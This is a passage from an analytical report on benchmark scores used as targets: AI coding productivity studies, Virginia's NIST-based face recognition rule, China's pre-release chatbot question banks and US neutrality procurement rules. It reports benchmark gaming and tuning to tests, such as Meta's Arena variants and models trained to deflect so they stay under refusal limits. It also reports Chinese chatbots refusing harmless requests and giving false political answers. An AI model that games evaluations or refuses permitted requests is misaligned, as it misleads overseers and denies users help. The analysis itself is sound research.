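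Studies of programmers at work give more direct evidence. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A year later, METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than before, but had only weak data on the size of the change. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have affected who volunteered. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their work from the study, which METR thinks made the measured speed-up too small.

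*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that turned a measure into a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Using records on 802 developers, the paper finds that the company nearly reached this target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with further use.

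The added pull requests were larger and more often contained new features or bug fixes, which suggests that the developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Merged code was not reverted or corrected more often than before. However, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, automated reviews overtook human ones, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. A merged pull request was therefore weaker evidence than before that a person had checked the code carefully. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it.

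*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured finished software as well as code. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools was associated with 180% more commits (recorded batches of changes to the code), 50% more projects and 30% more software releases.

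Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work unsupervised affect releases, because these agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits increased by 140%, still far more than releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to people, who still have to review the code and decide what to release. If they are right, the extra code can be good and still have a limited effect on finished software.

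Neither study tests how well a benchmark score predicts these gains, but both have some evidence on whether newer models helped more. Demirer et al. found that the effects of AI tools followed the timing of major model launches. He et al. found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of three launches, though they had no record of which model each developer used.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which.

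## Face recognition in Virginia: a benchmark score written into purchasing law

For four years, a benchmark score helped determine which face recognition software the police in Virginia could legally use. A law passed in April 2022 required the software to reach 98% "true positives" in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. The law expired on 1 July 2026. Police hardly used the technology in those years, and there is no public evidence that any vendor gamed the test. But software could meet the requirement in several ways without being accurate enough for police work.

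### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and normally reports a match if the score is above a threshold. In one-to-one matching, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at an automatic passport gate. In a one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a gallery, such as a police collection of mugshots, and returns the most similar faces.

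The true positive rate is the share of same-person pairs that the software correctly matches, and the false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly matches. NIST usually reports the miss rate instead of the true positive rate, and Virginia's 98% corresponds to a miss rate of 2%. The miss rate and the false match rate both depend on the threshold (NIST, 2020).

Developers send finished software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. By February 2023, NIST had evaluated more than 300 search algorithms from over 100 developers, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. The rules make it hard to tailor software to the test. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) explains that NIST supplies no training images and forbids the software to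 adapt to the test photographs. If NIST catches the software trying to contact a server, it stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. A developer may submit only once every four months, partly "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". NIST has since renamed the test, but the four-month limit still applies, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016).

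This is much better protection than SWE-bench or Chatbot Arena had. The tester is independent of the vendors, and the answers are not on the internet. A developer still learns something from each published result, but it gets three attempts a year, whereas Meta had 27 variants on Chatbot Arena within three months. Developers can also practise on public collections of similar pictures, including some mugshots, which may well make their software better at matching mugshots in general.

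### The 98% rule

Since July 2021 Virginia had banned local and campus police, but not the State Police, from using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. When legislators debated lifting the ban, one opponent cited Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to grainy security footage of a shoplifter (Insurance Journal, 2022). The law they passed allowed 14 uses, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person, and barred police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant.

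The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) required the software to score at least 98% true positives "within one or more datasets relevant to the application" in a NIST report and to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The state purchasing office decided which products met these conditions, and approved vendors had to supply NIST results every year to show that their products still qualified.

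The act set no number for the second condition. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors, summarises the law as requiring 98% "across all demographic groups". The act itself is weaker. An algorithm that scores 99.5% overall but 97% for one group would fail the rule in the summary, but it could pass the one in the act if the office considered the difference minimal. The act also does not specify which kind of error should vary little. Software could recognise two groups equally well and still produce ten times as many false matches for one as for the other.

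The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) made the first condition stricter by requiring 98% on at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or at least three of its search datasets. Fifteen algorithms had approval in August 2024, and the June 2025 directive listed at least 15 versions from vendors including Idemia and Clearview AI.

Virginia was the first state to require NIST testing of police face recognition, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). The association, which represents security companies, supported the law but acknowledged that NIST had not set up its programme "to establish or certify an accuracy standard". In Koyejo's terms, the state used a compass as a certificate. A general rise in scores would also weaken a fixed pass mark more than a ranking.

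### Why 98% needs a false match rate

Suppose an algorithm scores how similar two photographs are. Pairs of different people average 40 and pairs of the same person average 70, with both sets of scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of 5 in each. The police compare a suspect's photograph with photographs of 100,000 other people, and lower the match threshold step by step.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False match rate | Expected false matches in the gallery | Reaches 98%? |
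|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 84.1% | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | No |
| 60 | 97.7% | 1 in 32,000 | 3 | No |
| 59 | 98.6% | 1 in 14,000 | 7 | Yes |
| 55 | 99.9% | 1 in 740 | 135 | Yes |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 59 lets the same algorithm pass instead of fail, but more than doubles its false matches. A much worse algorithm, whose same-person pairs score only 60 on average, can also pass. With a threshold of 49, it has the same true positive rate of 98.6%, but it wrongly matches about 3,600 people in the gallery instead of 7.

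The act did not mention false matches. NIST's method makes up for much of this omission, because NIST usually fixes the rate of false matches first and then counts the misses. In a 2020 round of one-to-one tests, it allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons of mugshots (Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*). One version of the search test allows false matches in 3 of every 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery (Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*). A vendor cannot pass either test by loosening its threshold.

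But NIST also publishes search results without any threshold, and Virginia relied on these. The heading of the approved list refers to search results at "R=1, T=0". NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) uses R for the number of candidates examined and T for the threshold. A threshold of zero means an investigative search, in which the software always returns its best candidates. An algorithm therefore reached 98% if the right person came first in 98% of the searches for people who were in the gallery. Searches for people outside the gallery did not affect the score.

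Suppose police run 100 searches and the culprit is in the gallery in half of them. An algorithm that scores 98% puts the right person first in 49 of those 50. In the other 50 searches, the top candidate is the wrong person. So 51 of the 100 top candidates are wrong, even though the algorithm passes. This can be acceptable if an examiner checks every candidate, as Virginia's rules required. Neurotechnology, a vendor, likewise explains on its page about the test, *FRVT 1:N Identification*, that searches without a threshold need a human expert, who must reject every candidate if the person is not in the gallery. The accuracy of the whole process then depends heavily on the examiner, whose performance NIST's score does not measure.

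### Choosing the photographs

NIST's photographs vary widely in difficulty. Neurotechnology lists searches with frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures, and photographs from border crossings and kiosks. Some of these experiments use larger galleries or pictures taken many years apart. The act required a vendor to pass on only one relevant dataset, so a vendor could fail on webcam pictures and still qualify on mugshots. Vendors benefit from counting their best result, and luck plays little part because NIST's datasets are very large.

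Requiring three search datasets or five one-to-one datasets left less room for this, but the directive did not say what counted as a separate dataset. Neurotechnology lists three experiments that compare frontal mugshots with other mugshots: one with a gallery of 12 million, one with a gallery of 1.6 million, and one with photographs taken at least 12 years apart. If the office counted these as three datasets, an algorithm could pass without reaching 98% on a harder kind of picture.

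The one-to-one route has a different weakness, since police usually need to search a gallery. A false match rate of 1 in 100,000 is very low at a passport gate, but at the same threshold a search of a million people would produce about ten false matches. The act required datasets to be "relevant to the application", which could have ruled out approval on one-to-one results alone for most police uses. The directive repeated that phrase but did not specify which datasets were relevant to which uses.

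Mugshots are also much easier to match than many pictures police have, because the person faces the camera in good light. Police in Bristol can submit images from security cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept. launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. Alison Powers, policy director of the agency that oversees Virginia's public defenders, said in VPM News Focal Point's *Facial Recognition Technology* that algorithms do very well at matching one mugshot to another, but that accuracy drops significantly with blurrier surveillance photographs. An earlier NIST test also showed that faces in video are hard to identify, according to Lab Manager's *Identifying Faces in Video Images is Major Challenge, Report Shows*.

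The Security Industry Association replies that NIST's tests include images of varying quality and galleries at least as large as those of most police forces. That is a good argument for using NIST's results, but the law did not require a pass on any of the harder datasets, so buyers would have to check those results themselves. The mismatch between mugshots and security footage is a problem of construct validity that existed before Virginia tied purchases to the score. It could contribute to a Goodhart effect if vendors responded to the rule by improving only on the easy datasets.

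### The algorithm tested and the algorithm in use

A NIST score applies to one version of an algorithm. In a report on software from November 2018, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes the submissions as "prototypes from the research and development laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers". A vendor could therefore submit its most accurate version and sell another that is faster or cheaper to run. Meta did something similar with Llama 4 when it advertised the rating of a model that the public could not download.

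The State Police records show how a system's algorithm version can change without any deception. The police had a DataWorks Plus system that used algorithms from another company, Rank One Computing. In the report for 2022, the Virginia State Police (2024) named the algorithm as RankOne-014 and added that algorithms "are automatically updated during routine system maintenance". By March 2024 the system used RankOne-015, according to the Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024*. NIST had tested that version too, but with automatic updates, a police force can start using a new version before anyone has checked its score.

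The purchasing office recognised the risk, and its directive required each police force to confirm with the vendor that its algorithm was the one that had met the accuracy standard. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the vendor's word. NIST checks more strictly before each test by running the software on sample images and comparing the output with the developer's own. Police could have compared their installed system with the tested version in the same way.

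The state can renew an algorithm's approval each year without a new test. Grother and colleagues report that NIST runs only a developer's two most recent algorithms on new datasets, so a police force that keeps an older version may have to rely on the same result year after year. Renewal is still valuable because it gives the state a regular chance to withdraw approval and to ask which version is in use.

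### Four years with few users

The law required police to publish each year how often they used face recognition. The Virginia State Police reported no searches in 2022, 2024 or 2025. They stopped using their system in March 2024 and had not replaced it by the time of their *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025*.

The law also called for a state review of how police used the technology. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025), published that November, found that no police department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024. The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus police departments, and three of the 154 that gave usable replies had used face recognition. Two had withheld their figures to protect ongoing investigations, which the law allowed, and the third had not known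 that it had to report.

Departments that did not use the technology most often cited lack of money, lack of staff, never having considered it, and doubts that it would help with their usual cases. Fewer cited the difficulty of complying with the state's rules. With no usage data, the review made no recommendations about police use. Bristol started using Clearview AI in June 2025, too late for the review. The approved list named version clearviewai-001, but Biometric Update's account of the Bristol programme does not give the version the police used.

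There is also no public evidence that vendors tuned their submissions to NIST's photographs, or sold Virginia's police a weaker algorithm than the one NIST had tested. This is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone could have noticed. To detect tuning, researchers would need to compare NIST scores with results on new photographs from police cases, and there were almost no such cases. VPM reported no known misidentifications in Virginia, but so few departments used the software that this is also weak evidence.

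The rule also seems to have given vendors little motive to cheat. In February 2023 Idemia's algorithm correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's largest mugshot test. The 98% mark allows nearly 17 times as many misses as that, so a leading vendor had no need to tune its algorithm to pass on mugshots. Virginia's police were also a very small market. A high place in NIST's ranking is probably worth more, since vendors can advertise it to customers everywhere. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* reports the company's announcement that it came first in most of the search scenarios. If vendors tune their algorithms to NIST's test, the ranking is a more likely cause than Virginia's pass mark.

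Virginia's law is therefore documented as creating a risk of a Goodhart effect, but no such effect has been documented there. When the law expired, the 2021 restriction came back into force. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* again bars campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly permits it. According to VPAP (2021), the 2021 act applied the same restriction to local police. That act never covered the State Police, so the old ban did not replace their 98% pass mark when the section that set it, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, expired the same day.

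## China's question banks: a test that chatbots must pass before release

China sets pass marks for hundreds of chatbots and other AI services open to the public, whereas Virginia's pass mark covered software that hardly any police department used. Before release, a Chinese developer must show that its model gives acceptable answers to sensitive questions, refuses the worst of them and still answers harmless questions. Developers write the questions, and officials then run separate tests. Companies clearly prepare for the test, and Chinese chatbots refuse far more political questions than American ones do. It is harder to tell whether this preparation makes the score less accurate, because the resulting behaviour may be exactly what the regulator wants.

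### Which services must register

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu summarise the two most relevant articles in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. One requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The other requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release.

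According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the phrase generally covers every public chatbot or image generator, whether people use it through a chat window or a programming interface (API). Applications that call a model already on file are registered separately with local regulators. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 services filed and 435 applications registered by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert lists another 72 for March and April.

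The question banks are part of the security assessment. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out the details. It followed a technical document of February 2024. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek among the drafting organisations, so some of the companies that take the test helped to write its rules. *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the May 2024 draft, describes the standard as a recommendation that may become binding in practice. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, treats it as more than advisory because developers need to meet it to get approval.

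### Three banks and their pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion, undermining national unity and promoting violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include infringing copyright, invading privacy, and giving badly wrong answers in fields such as medicine. The developer builds three question banks around these risks and tests the model on random samples from each. The sizes in the table are minimums.

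| Bank | Size | Coverage | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks, with 50 questions on each of the first 17 and 20 on each of the others | 1,000 for checking by people and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The first 17 risks, with 20 questions on each | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's system, history, culture and similar subjects, plus gender, age, occupation and health, with 20 questions on each | 300 | At most 5% refused |

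Developers must update the banks every month. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they update every week.

The 90% mark applies to the general bank as a whole. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 on each of the eight risks under core socialist values. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on four of those risks and still reach 90%. Officials would be very unlikely to approve such a model, which may be one reason they also run their own tests.

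An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The standard also asks developers to make answers more accurate and more helpful, but it sets no pass mark for general accuracy, and the assessor checks only that the developer has technical measures to improve accuracy and helpfulness. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that developers put more effort into the parts that are scored.

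### Who runs the test

Developers write the questions and run the tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency instead, but Bit Wise reports that practically nobody did in 2024. Developers then submit the questions, the keyword list and their rules for labelling training data with their application.

The authorities also test the models directly, over several rounds, according to ChinaTalk. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou described one such test in a Financial Times article of July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. The employee said that a special team from the regulator carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The model failed the first time, for reasons that were not very clear, so the company asked its peers for advice. The model passed on the second attempt, after "a bit of guessing and adjusting" in a process that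 took months. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that officials also examined training data and safety procedures.

If officials keep their questions secret, their test works somewhat like a fresh test set and can catch a model that does well only on its developer's own question bank. But developers can retake the test and share information with each other, so they gradually learn what the officials ask. The results are not public, so outside researchers cannot compare a company's score on its own bank with its score on the official questions.

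### Why the test counts needless refusals

A model that refuses every question never gives a forbidden answer. In July 2024, most Chinese chatbots refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 4 June 1989, or whether President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh. Language Log reports that some companies blocked every question that touched on Xi.

The Financial Times also reported that the regulator had limited refusals during the tests to 5% of questions. The current standard applies that limit only to the bank of harmless questions and requires the model to refuse at least 95% of those in the forbidden bank. The 5% limit dates from the February 2024 document, so it may have been a response to chatbots that refused too much or a precaution against them.

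The next table gives invented results for four models. To pass, a model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and at most 15 of the 300 harmless ones.

| Model | Forbidden questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 300 (100%) | 300 (100%) | Fails on harmless questions |
| Answers everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | Fails on forbidden questions |
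| Refuses any question with a listed keyword | 288 (96%) | 60 (20%) | Fails on harmless questions |
| Judges each question by its meaning | 288 (96%) | 12 (4%) | Passes both |

According to CEIAS, a refusal counts as an acceptable answer on the general bank, so the model that refuses everything would probably get full marks there too. The test can catch such a model only with the harmless questions.

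Using two opposite measures is a good defence against crude strategies, but its strength depends on who writes the harmless questions. The standard requires only 20 of the 500 to be about China's system. A model that refused all 20 and answered the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 4%, and would pass about 95% of the time when tested on a random sample of 300. CEIAS likewise points out that a model can stay under the limit while refusing many harmless questions close to sensitive subjects. A company has little reason to fill its bank with such questions.

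### Coaching for the test

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that specialised agencies were helping companies pass the test. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises the article and describes a "cottage industry" that works like exam tutoring. The summary also refers to a 2,000-question exam in which models must refuse 95% of sensitive prompts, which confuses two question banks in the standard. The general bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, while the 95% requirement applies to a separate bank.

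Some of this business existed earlier. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance help, recommended writing 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and aiming to refuse 97% of the forbidden ones instead of 95%. According to Bit Wise, it told customers that the regulator's provincial offices often demanded more than the published marks. NetEase gains if the test sounds difficult, but the employee's account from Hangzhou also suggests that companies had to meet unwritten expectations.

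The standard suggests that developers prepare by collecting questions that make their model produce risky answers, using them to improve the model, and then testing it again. It does not require these questions to differ from the ones in the assessment. Training on the test questions would be contamination in a mathematics benchmark, but a Chinese developer can do much the same openly and within the rules, so this preparation is not gaming. There are no public figures on how much it raises scores, or on whether models prepared this way do worse on unfamiliar questions.

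### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, generally in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution does not fully explain the Chinese models' higher refusal rates.

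Some refusals were unnecessary. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Models also gave false answers, which do not add to their refusal rates. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

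Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled design in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and varied only the place. A request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented cities. They gave the requests in English to four Chinese models, four American ones and two smaller models with downloadable weights.

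| Place in the request | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented country | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers replaced the Canadian city with Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

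The Chinese models were most reluctant to help people organise, refusing 59.7% of requests that involved organising others and 32.6% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government, and 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three that never declined the task correctly labelled 95% of this criticism as not mobilising anyone.

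Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. In Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the question without refusing outright, for example by sending the user to official channels or hedging heavily, compared with 2% in English. A limit on refusals could encourage such deflections, because a developer can lower its refusal rate by training the model to deflect if the assessor does not count deflections as refusals. The standard does not define a refusal. But nobody has shown that the limit caused the deflections, and the language itself could also explain them, since the experiment was not run in Chinese on American models.

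### Differences by language

Counting refusals misses answers that repeat the official position. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and treated Taiwan separately. Another AI model, Claude, scored how much the answers discussed China instead of the country in question. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, official framing dominated 24% of answers in English and 59% in Mandarin.

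The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured something similar in November 2025. It asked Kimi K2 Thinking a set of questions and counted how many Communist Party talking points the answers agreed with.

| Model | Measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Official framing takes over | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Official framing takes over | 35% | 75% |
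| GLM-5 | Official framing takes over | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Official framing takes over | about 14% | about 14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreement with talking points | 7% | 26% |

The two measures are not comparable, and both have weaknesses. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and relied on an AI judge, while CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result. Both indicate that a check in English alone would miss much of the effect. Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The standard requires question banks to cover every language a service supports but sets no minimum number of questions per language, so a developer could write most of its bank in Chinese.

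### The app and the downloadable model

The same model can behave differently depending on how people access it. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested 20 models on questions about companies' annual reports. Content filters blocked legitimate questions to the Chinese models in 0.08% of attempts, and the refusals depended on the access route as much as on the model, so at least some of the filtering probably happens outside the model. Apps can add further layers of filtering. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot's app erase whole conversations, and a reader of Bit Wise's explainer described DeepSeek starting an answer and then deleting it.

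But some restrictions are in the model itself. People can download DeepSeek's R1 and run it without the company's filters. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the model still showed censorship-like behaviour, as did models trained on its output. The standard gives developers a reason to build restrictions into the model, because it defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing. Read literally, this definition prevents a developer from reaching the 90% mark by filtering out bad answers afterwards. R1 came out before the standard took effect, so the definition does not explain its behaviour.

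Later training can change these answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model that others derived from it answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". So the approval a Chinese company receives for its model is a poor guide to how a modified copy will answer abroad.

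### How much the test explains

The Interim Measures and the test may have caused much of this behaviour, but the studies cannot separate their effects from those of other causes. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals in Pan and Xu's study, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. This suggests that the Measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM also originated at a university and may have differed for that reason.

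Training data is another possible cause. Decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese internet, while state media supplies plenty of text on others. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in Nature traced part of this kind of influence to state-controlled media in training data. The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment also refused more often when a request concerned China. These models did not have to pass the Chinese test, so the test cannot be the whole explanation.

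### When conformity is the aim

Many of these findings may be good news for the regulator, which wants chatbots to conform to official positions, not to show the political neutrality that American purchasing rules call for. If conformity is the quality it cares about, an acceptable answer to a sensitive question is part of that quality, not just a sign of it. A company that hires an agency and retrains its model until the model answers acceptably has done what the rule was meant to make it do. On-base percentage resists distortion for a similar reason, since a batter can raise it only by helping the team.

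This argument works only if models also conform on questions outside the bank. A model could learn the right answers to familiar questions and go wrong on a new wording, and Bit Wise notes that the draft standard did not require testers to try to trick the model. Officials do not rely on the test alone. In a campaign from April to July 2025, they had companies improve their filters and stop using questionable data. A newsletter from a Chinese law firm, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first phase of another campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. Many of these may never have registered, so the figure is not a failure rate for the test. Still, checks after release give companies a reason to prepare for more than the questions in their own bank.

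Needless refusals are a harder problem for the argument, because the regulator's own standard forbids them. It requires developers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. A request for help with a lawful petition supporting the government hardly seems extreme, and a question about visiting the Great Wall certainly isn't. If models that refuse such requests pass, the 5% limit is a weak measure of whether models answer the questions the regulator says they should. Officials may still prefer too many refusals to too few, but excess refusals have a drawback for them too. Liu and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments usually tolerate some criticism because it reveals grievances and failed policies, and a model that refuses to help write such criticism cuts off some of that information.

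China's leaders also want a strong AI industry. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a policy that swings between control and growth, with more control when leaders see the country as technologically strong. According to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), some officials are wary of overregulating in case China falls behind the United States. For them, a test that made chatbots obedient but much less useful would be a partial failure.

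People outside the Chinese government may want something different from a chatbot. An analyst in Estonia who asks about Estonian politics, for example, needs an accurate answer. If preparation for the test has taught the model to recite Chinese policy instead, the training that raised its score has made it less useful to her.

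## Political neutrality scores in US government purchasing

China tests a chatbot's political answers before a company may release it, while the US government sets political conditions only for the models it buys. A July 2025 order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and in January 2026 the Pentagon decided to make benchmarks for "model objectivity" a main criterion in its purchases. The Pentagon does not seem to have published such a benchmark by December 2026, and there is no public sign that an agency has chosen or dropped a model because of a neutrality score. Nobody has yet observed a Goodhart effect here, but the incentives create a risk of one. The tests that developers have published show how a model could score well without being more accurate or more useful.

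### From an executive order to a purchasing criterion

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means it does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers also may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that violates these principles and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

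The administration bases its case on a few incidents. One image model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, and another refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The administration argues that developers had sacrificed accuracy to a social agenda and that the government should not pay for that. However, the order advises the government to hesitate before regulating what private customers can buy.

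In December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies. A memo from its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), lists what agencies must request from every vendor of a language model and what they may request if they need more. The memo is usually called M-26-04.

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
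|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable use | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as pairs of prompts on political topics |
| A model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the product | Benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
| Guides for users | The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and details of content filters |
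| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Any changes made to comply with another government's rules |

Cards often include some benchmark scores, but no agency has to ask for a neutrality score. The memo names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* says the memo does not rule out any particular model and only requires vendors to supply information. A footnote lets agencies use that information to compare offers if the solicitation lists it as an evaluation factor, so an agency could rank vendors on neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

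The secretary of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) went further in a memo on 9 January, telling the department's chief digital and AI office to establish benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days "as a primary procurement criterion" (Department of War, 2026). The memo gives equal status to speed, requiring vendors to make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release.

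The two criteria may well conflict. Each new model would need an objectivity result within a month, and the memo tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The 30-day rule is itself a proxy for how up to date the military's models are. Since the 30 days start at public release, a vendor could meet the limit by delaying that release until the military version was ready, without the military getting the model any sooner.

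### What agencies had adopted by December 2026

The deadline for the objectivity benchmarks was 9 April 2026. R Street's *Tech leader* quotes an objection that 90 days was "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still listed objectivity as a primary criterion in its *Artificial Intelligence*. That month the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on the two principles from the executive order. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) describes the guidance as templates and contract wording that specify which documents vendors should supply, and mentions no benchmark.

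The Pentagon may have an unpublished benchmark, or it may lack the staff to build one. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

The Department of Energy has the most detailed testing rule. The contract clause in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires vendors to test for systematic ideological bias, including with prompt pairs where feasible, on test suites that the government defines or approves. Vendors must check compliance again every year and provide a summary on request. If a vendor does not fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. But the clause does not specify how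 large a difference between answers counts as bias.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use, started with a stronger rule and then weakened it. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed officials to test a vendor's system at any time using the government's own benchmarks and to keep the questions and method secret. Secrecy makes a test hard to prepare for, but it also prevents a vendor who fails from checking whether the test was fair.

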